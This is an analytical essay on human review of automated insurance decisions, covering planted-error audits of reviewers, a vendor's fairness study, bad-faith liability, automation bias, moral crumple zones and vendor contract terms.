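An insurer can plant errors in files and add them to the reviewers' queue. It knows the right answers because it created the errors. If it adds five of these files a week, it will have 60 after twelve weeks. If the reviewers correct 42 of them, their correction rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 80%. The hypothetical insurer had to assume this rate when it set its threshold.

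Planting errors earlier in the process tests the flagging too. If the insurer slips 100 faulty claims in among new ones, the software might flag 60 and the reviewers correct 42 of those. In that case the software missed 40 errors and the reviewers missed 18, so the insurer should probably improve the software before it retrains the staff.

The main weakness of testing reviewers with planted errors is that somebody has to invent the errors. A wrong date or a payment above the policy limit is easy to plant and fairly easy to spot. It is harder to think of an error such as misreading a statement that a customer used to deliver food as saying that she still does. Basing planted files on mistakes found in random samples makes them more realistic. The insurer also needs to plant files in which the decision looks suspicious but is correct, since reviewers who overturn every odd-looking decision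 would otherwise get a perfect score.

Giving two reviewers the same files measures how much the decision depends on who makes it. Their raw agreement is hard to interpret, because two people who each overrode a random 13% of files without reading them would still agree on 77%, since both would usually confirm.

Paired reviews can also help estimate the total number of errors, including those neither reviewer found. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, finds 84 real errors in the 800 flagged files, and 59 of these are the same. The second reviewer has then found 59 of the first one's 84, or 70%. If she finds the same share of all errors, the total is 84 / 0.70, or about 120. This assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. In practice, both tend to miss the errors in hard files, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the true total were 120 but the overlap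 were 75 instead of 59, the estimate would be 94, which is 26 too few.

### Anterior's test of its own system

When there is no independent answer to whether a decision was correct, companies often measure how well software agrees with reviewers. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) used this method in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* to test whether a system makes more errors for some groups of patients. All three work for Anterior, which makes the system. It reads medical records and recommends either approving a request or escalating it for further review, but never recommends a denial.

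The team used 7,166 real cases under 27 medical guidelines. Registered nurses had reviewed each case with the same documents and the same two choices, approval or escalation. The team counted an error whenever the system's recommendation differed from the nurse's decision. It compared error rates rather than approval rates because medical needs legitimately differ by age and sex.

| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | 95% range for the difference, in points |
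|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to +0.7 |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to +0.7 |
| Non-white and white patients | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to +3.7 |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to +2.8 |

Before the comparison, the team decided to treat differences of up to 5 points as too small to matter. The differences by sex, age and socioeconomic status (inferred from the type of insurance plan) were all within that limit. The result for race was inconclusive. Few records stated the patient's race, so the test had only about an even chance of detecting a 5-point gap, and the range went beyond 5 points once the team adjusted for the guideline and other characteristics.

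A five-percentage-point allowance is generous when the error rate is about 6%. One group's error rate could be 6% and another's 10.9%, nearly twice as high, and the difference would still count as negligible. The results for sex and age would pass a much stricter test, but those for socioeconomic status would fail even a 2-point test.

The measure also combines unnecessary escalations, which make patients wait, with false approvals, which mainly cost the insurer money. If the system escalated too many women's requests and approved too many men's, women and men could have the same overall error rate even though women waited longer.

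The measured error rate shows how often the system disagrees with nurses, not how often it is wrong, and Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses' decisions may contain variability or bias. If nurses needlessly escalated 10% of requests from poorer patients and 2% from richer ones, and the system made exactly the same decisions, its measured error rate would be zero for both groups. Automation bias could also lower the measured error rate if the nurses saw the system's recommendation before deciding, and the paper doesn't make clear whether they did.

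A vendor's test of its own product still has some value when the vendor publishes its method and an inconclusive result, as Anterior did. An insurer that buys such a system could ask outside clinicians to decide a few hundred past cases without seeing the system's recommendation or the nurse's decision. Selvaraj and colleagues also call for routine independent audits.

### Refused applicants

An expert can usually re-decide a claim because the accident or illness has already happened. Whether an underwriting decision was right depends on later claims, and the insurer never sees those of the applicants it refused. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Leitão and colleagues give the example of online purchases, where a company can discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it let the purchase go through.

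An insurer has no claims data for the applicants it refused, so its records can show that it accepted too many bad risks but not that it refused too many good ones. Overrides provide some of the missing data, because underwriters sometimes accept applicants the software would refuse. But underwriters choose the applicants who look best to them, so those applicants' later claims don't show what the others would have claimed.

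One partial remedy is to compare underwriters by their visible outcomes. Suppose the insurer assigns applications at random and two underwriters each refuse 10%. If 5% of the customers accepted by the first later make a claim, and 3% of those accepted by the second do, the second probably chose better, although nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have made claims. Leitão and colleagues also mention filling in missing outcomes where experts agree. If five underwriters independently refuse the same applicant, the insurer counts the refusal as right, but this carries over any prejudice the five share.

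An insurer could instead accept a small random share of the applicants its software would refuse, and track their claims. This gives an unbiased answer, but slowly. If ordinary houses have a 5% chance of a claim each year and the houses the software would refuse have a 10% chance, 50 policies on the latter would produce about five claims in a year instead of two or three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. For rare, expensive losses such as house fires, the wait could last decades. A blind second opinion can at least check whether a refusal followed the insurer's underwriting rules, though not whether those rules are sound.

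### Reviewers who change with practice

Reviewers' reliance on the software changes with use, so an audit carried out in the first month may no longer describe them a year later. Wang and Baiocchi show that this change biases the results of a common kind of trial, in which each case is randomly assigned to be reviewed with or without the software's recommendation. The same reviewer decides both kinds of case, so habits she forms on the assisted cases carry over to the unassisted ones used for comparison.

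Their alternative randomly assigns reviewers rather than cases. Some reviewers always have the software, some never do, and others receive or lose it on different dates. Comparing long-standing users with reviewers who have just received the software shows the effect of habit. Comparing reviewers who have just lost it with those who never had it shows whether the former users' own skill has declined. The software must stay the same throughout, which may be hard if the insurer retrains it every few months.

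A company with dozens of reviewers could run such a trial, but the invented insurer has only two. It can still repeat the test with planted errors every quarter, using files of similar difficulty. If the reviewers correct 42 of 60 planted errors in the first quarter and 30 of 60 a year later, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 40 comparisons. If the files and the 3% of wrongful overrides stayed the same, the override rate would fall from 13% to 10%, and a manager could easily mistake that drop for an improvement in the software.

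## Who answers for a decision that a person reviewed

Suppose the insurer refuses to pay the driver who stopped delivering food in March. A vendor's language model had summarized her statement as if she still delivered food, and recommended refusal. The adjuster, who had 40 files to finish that day, read the summary but not the statement and confirmed the refusal. The driver loses $1,900 that her insurer owed her.

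The adjuster made the last mistake. But she did not choose the model, set the target or put the full statement behind a link.

### The reviewer

The adjuster owes her employer careful work, and the employer can discipline her for not reading the statement. The driver has no contract with her and would normally pursue the insurer.

A physician who denies cover also answers to the board that licensed her, although American states differ on whether doing so counts as practising medicine. Where the law lets only physicians deny cover, she has some power over the insurer, but it can give the file to a more compliant colleague.

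Actuaries seldom decide individual claims, but they answer for the models behind prices and reserves. Under Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, the American standard on modelling, actuaries who rely on a vendor's model that they cannot fully examine should disclose how much they relied on it. The disclosure warns readers of the actuary's report, but a customer who gets a wrong price will probably never see it.

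### The insurer and the law of bad faith

The insurer owes the driver the $1,900 under her policy, no matter who built the model. EIOPA's position in Europe is also that insurers remain responsible for systems they buy.

American courts developed the law of bad faith to deter insurers from wrongly refusing claims. It lets a customer recover more than the policy amount if her own insurer refused to pay without adequate reason. If the insurer only had to pay what it already owed, a wrongful refusal would cost it little even if the customer sued.

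Schwarcz (2026) explains in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* that the tests for bad faith vary by state. A common test is whether the insurer's duty to pay was "fairly debatable". Many states also require proof that the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis for refusing to pay, or recklessly disregarded that possibility.

The driver has a good case on the first test, because her own statement contradicts the refusal. Knowledge is harder to prove, since the adjuster never read the words "stopped in March". The driver's lawyer could argue that an insurer is reckless if it gives adjusters about ten minutes per file and hides the original documents behind a summary. The insurer would call the refusal one employee's honest mistake. The outcome could depend on how the adjuster handled her other files.

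Suppose the driver was still delivering food in June. The refusal would be correct, even though nobody had read her statement. In almost every state she could not recover for the poor handling alone, because she would have to show at least that the refusal was wrong. Schwarcz finds only a handful of exceptions, including Washington, whose courts allow a claim for a bad-faith investigation even if the insurer was right about cover.

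Schwarcz wants courts to give more weight to how insurers reach decisions and to treat heavily automated denials without meaningful human oversight as strong evidence of bad faith. Some states could allow a bad-faith claim even when the denial was correct, while others could presume that the insurer was reckless unless it showed otherwise. Under either rule, the outcome would depend on what the court counted as meaningful oversight. If any recorded approval were enough, insurers could protect themselves by having reviewers approve denials without reading anything.

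Three lawyers, Borja, Currie and Masters (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Insurance Industry and Bad Faith Risk*, expect customers to base bad-faith claims on faulty design, negligent oversight or the improper use of AI to deny claims. Two lawsuits they describe, both still pending in February 2025, concern the system more than any single reviewer:

- California alleges that Progressive customized its valuation software to produce low values for written-off cars, then presented those values to customers as the cars' actual cash value.
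- Two Black homeowners allege that State Farm's algorithms led to longer delays, more paperwork and less cover for Black customers than for white neighbours with similar damage. A federal court allowed the case to proceed in 2023 under the Fair Housing Act, and the plaintiffs did not claim bad faith.

An adjuster's approval of each payment would not rebut either allegation. She could check every figure against the software's valuation and still approve a payment that was too low, because the fault was in the valuation itself.

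### The vendor and the board

The vendor owes the insurer whatever it promised in their contract. The driver has no contract with the vendor, so she experiences the vendor's mistake as a refusal from her insurer.

For life and health insurance pricing, the EU's AI Act will also place duties directly on the system's maker. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that only the maker has to enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias also has organizational causes that the maker doesn't control. If an underwriter accepts a bad price because she has 40 to check in a morning, the maker may still have met all its duties under the Act.

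Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, someone has to know what an unbiased person would have decided, and often nobody does.

EIOPA holds the board responsible for the overall use of AI. But directors generally owe their duties to the company, so a supervisor is more likely than the driver to hold them to account. The board had more control over this refusal than the adjuster, since it could have paid for more reviewers or rejected the model. If a test had shown that reviewers missed 30% of planted errors and the board had still kept the target of 40 files, the board would be largely responsible for the next missed error.

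### Green's case against oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the most thorough critique of human oversight as a safeguard. It covers 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that staff may depart from the software's advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

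Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these rules require. A nominal reviewer is enough to escape a ban on solely automated decisions. Reviewers with real discretion accept many wrong outputs and often override the right ones. In London, for example, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Rules that require meaningful review rely on explanations and training, but Green cites evidence that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice and that training doesn't eliminate automation bias.

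Green argues that rules requiring human review do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. A Wisconsin court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Green objects that the score is useless if it can't change a sentence and needs to be accurate if it can. An insurer has the same difficulty if it claims both that its software improves denials and that the software never influences them.

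If staff must often override a system, Green would have the agency improve it or stop using it. He would still allow human review, but he would require agencies to show that it works before they rely on it.

Green's first claim now looks too broad, because child-protection workers in two American counties did fairly well with risk scores. He acknowledges the evidence from one of those counties. But the meta-analyses found mixed results, so an insurer has no basis for assuming that its own reviewers will catch the errors.

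Green's second claim doesn't depend on how good the reviewers are. Even perfect reviewers could lend legitimacy to a system that nobody should use, such as one that correctly applies an unlawful pricing rule. He writes about governments, though he notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. An insurer also gains from the appearance of review, because a customer may be less likely to challenge a refusal that a named adjuster has signed.

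### The moral crumple zone

Green also warns that oversight rules shift blame from the people who choose a system to the staff who operate it. Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and the operators, believing there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running.

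In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognize her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish does not think every automated system produces this result. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and the accidents became widely known only after months of investigation.

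Wrongful denials usually come to light slowly, as the problems in the Therac-25 case did. Patients have sued Cigna and UnitedHealth rather than the physicians who signed the denials. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, most of which the law leaves with the insurer.

Inside the company, however, the adjuster is easy to blame. Her name is on the refusal, and she could have opened the true statement with one click. Disciplining her costs the insurer less than replacing the model or lowering the target, and it lets managers tell a regulator that they have dealt with the problem. To judge her fairly, investigators would need to know how many of her colleagues confirmed similar refusals. If 12 of 20 adjusters given the same file make the same mistake, retraining one of them will not fix it.

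### What reviewers can add

Defenders of human review can reply that a reviewer may have information the model lacks. The adjuster in the flooded-kitchen case overturned a denial because she had asked for water meter readings. Green would add any missing factor to the algorithm, but an insurer can't list in advance every fact that a plumber or neighbour might mention on the phone.

This reply works only if the insurer lets reviewers look for such facts, and it has a financial incentive not to. The insurer pays for the time reviewers spend on each phone call, and if a call shows that a proposed denial is wrong, it must also pay the claim. An insurer that considered only its own costs would let reviewers investigate suspicious payments thoroughly but give them only a short summary of each proposed denial.

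Schwarcz offers a different defence of human review that does not depend on reviewers being more accurate. Research on courts, workplaces and police encounters finds that people care about a fair process independently of the result. They want to give their side, be treated with respect, and deal with a neutral decision-maker whose motives they trust. On this view, a customer whose documents went only to an algorithm has been harmed even if the refusal was correct, because nobody considered what she said.

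Schwarcz acknowledges the objection that attitudes to machines may change. He cites research in which AI responses made people feel heard, though less so when the responses were labeled as AI. He answers that an insurer, unlike a chatbot consulted for advice, has power over the customer's money. This is plausible, but most of his evidence comes from outside insurance.

The interest in being heard also supports more demanding review than many insurers provide, since a reviewer who never speaks to the driver or reads her statement hasn't really heard her. Schwarcz considers it a weaker safeguard for a person to check a finished recommendation than to judge the case from the start, because the reviewer tends to anchor on the software's answer and needs reasons to depart from it.

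The same research finds that people accept bad outcomes more readily if the process seems fair. An insurer could therefore reduce appeals against wrong denials by training staff to listen sympathetically, without giving them the power to change a decision. Customers who want to be heard need a reviewer who can act on what they say.

### Proof before use

Green proposes another way to keep human review. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to publish evidence that people can oversee it and that using the two together improves decisions. Researchers would test the arrangement first with laypeople, then with the staff who will use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the result, and monitoring would continue afterwards. None of the policies he surveyed required testing people and software together.

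An insurance regulator could ask for something similar, such as a test in which reviewers work at the planned speed through cases that include deliberately wrong denials. This would also avoid part of the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, because the tester knows the right answers.

An insurer that designed its own test could make it easier to pass by planting obvious errors, choosing its best adjusters or dropping the time limit. It would have a reason to, because a failed test would delay a system that saves money. An outside examiner should choose the files, and the insurer should have to repeat the test when it changes the model or the workload.

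### "We are already liable"

Insurers can argue that none of this needs new rules because they are liable for a wrongful denial whatever tool they use. Their lawyers accept that an insurer's duty continues when it uses automated tools. McGuireWoods, a law firm, warns that these tools can't replace a thoughtful evaluation of the claim. *Insurance Coverage and Bad Faith*, written in cooperation with an AI task force of the defence lawyers' organization DRI, also treats algorithms as a new source of legal risk.

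The argument is right about who is liable, but liability deters wrongful denials only if enough customers enforce it. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims of $1,900 each. If 20 customers sue and recover only what their policies promised, the insurer pays $38,000 and keeps $1,862,000. To remove that gain, each of the 20 would have to receive an extra $93,100. In general, the extra award per successful customer has to be:

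L × (1 − q) / q

Here L is the amount owed and q is the share of wrongly refused customers who win. If q were 10% instead of 2%, an extra $17,100 for each customer who won would be enough. Legal fees, fines and lost business reduce these figures.

Bad-faith awards can be much larger. In Connecticut, Travelers had to pay a homeowner $1.5 million for breach of contract and emotional distress after it accused him of trying to burn down his house, although a fire official had found the fire accidental. But such cases involve a serious accusation or a large loss, and few lawyers would take the driver's $1,900 case.

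State enforcement can cover customers who never complained. In the Progressive case, California seeks at least $2,500 for each violation, plus the profits. If a state could recover $2,500 plus the original $1,900 for every wrongful refusal, the insurer would lose money on average if the chance of enforcement exceeded about 43%.

These sums also affect how hard a company looks for its own mistakes, even if no manager plans wrongful refusals. Borja and colleagues discuss one author's theory that settlement software could learn from how customers respond to low offers. It would raise later offers if customers rejected the low ones, and keep offering the same or less if they accepted. Borja and colleagues note that the author cites no evidence that insurers give software such instructions, and that underpaid customers may leave or sue. But they accept that a lack of complaints doesn't prove the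 offers were fair, since customers may not realize that theirs were low.

### Records that would settle the question

To decide who was at fault for the driver's refusal, an outsider would need to know what the adjuster saw and did.

| Record | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, input and output | Whether the model wrote the false summary or someone edited it | The vendor may have retired that version, so nobody can rerun it |
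| Flag and its reason | Whether the adjuster had a warning about the summary | The absence of a flag may mean only that the detector failed |
| Time spent | Whether she had time to read the statement | A file can stay open while she does something else |
| Information shown and opened | Whether the statement was on her screen, behind a link or missing | Opening a document is not the same as reading it |
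| Reason given | Whether she relied on facts from the statement | A language model may have drafted the reason |

One file could show that the adjuster made a mistake. It would take the same records for hundreds of refusals, along with staff targets and the results of any tests, to find out whether the insurer made such mistakes likely.

Insurers' records about a model may not include any of this. EIOPA's examples for higher-risk systems cover the reasons for using AI, the training data, the code, the performance measures and the staff who designed the system. An auditor could use those records to reconstruct how the model worked, but not to find out whether the adjuster opened the statement.

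Lawyers who defend insurers have their own reasons to want a fuller claim file. JD Supra's *AI Tools and Bad Faith Risk in Insurance Claim Handling* advises recording what the tool contributed, whether anyone tested its output against the evidence, and why the adjuster followed or rejected it. Such a file can help an insurer defend itself if its reviewers were careful, but an insurer with careless reviewers may prefer to keep fewer records unless courts and regulators treat missing records as evidence against it.

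How much an insurer discloses about an automated system depends on who is asking. EIOPA expects insurers to give supervisors and auditors a comprehensive explanation of the system, and to give customers who ask a plain account of how it influenced a decision that materially affected them. In the United States, the driver may receive only a refusal letter unless she sues. A court can then order the insurer to produce more, as the Minnesota court did in the UnitedHealth case. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers for policyholders recommend asking for the AI's training data as well. Such a request would cost far more than $1,900, so realistically only regulators and lawyers bringing class actions can investigate small claims.

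### What to put in the vendor's contract

A vendor contract can prevent even the insurer from getting these records. The vendor may store the logs on its own computers and delete them after 90 days, replace the model without keeping the old version, or treat the model's design as a trade secret. When the driver's lawyer asks a year later why the model recommended refusal, the insurer may have no records that explain it.

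EIOPA recommends contract clauses against such secrecy but doesn't draft them. For the driver's claim, useful terms would require the vendor to:

- keep each version of the model, with its settings, for as long as customers can sue over its decisions
- give the insurer its own copy of every input, output and flag in a readable format
- allow disclosure to courts, regulators and auditors, with protection for genuine trade secrets
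- announce changes in advance, so that the insurer can test them with its reviewers
- hand over the records if the contract ends or the vendor goes out of business.

The insurer has to negotiate these terms before it signs, because it has little leverage once its claims department depends on the product. Borja and colleagues also advise insurers to vet vendors, find out what data the model was trained on, and build the policy's terms into the model.

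The contract should also settle who bears the cost of a faulty model. If the vendor's liability is capped at one year's fees, or $200,000, and a bad update causes the insurer to wrongly refuse 1,000 claims of $1,900 each, the insurer must pay the other $1.7 million. A higher cap would give the vendor more reason to test its updates, but it would not reduce what the insurer owes the driver, who should not have to wait for the two companies to settle their dispute.
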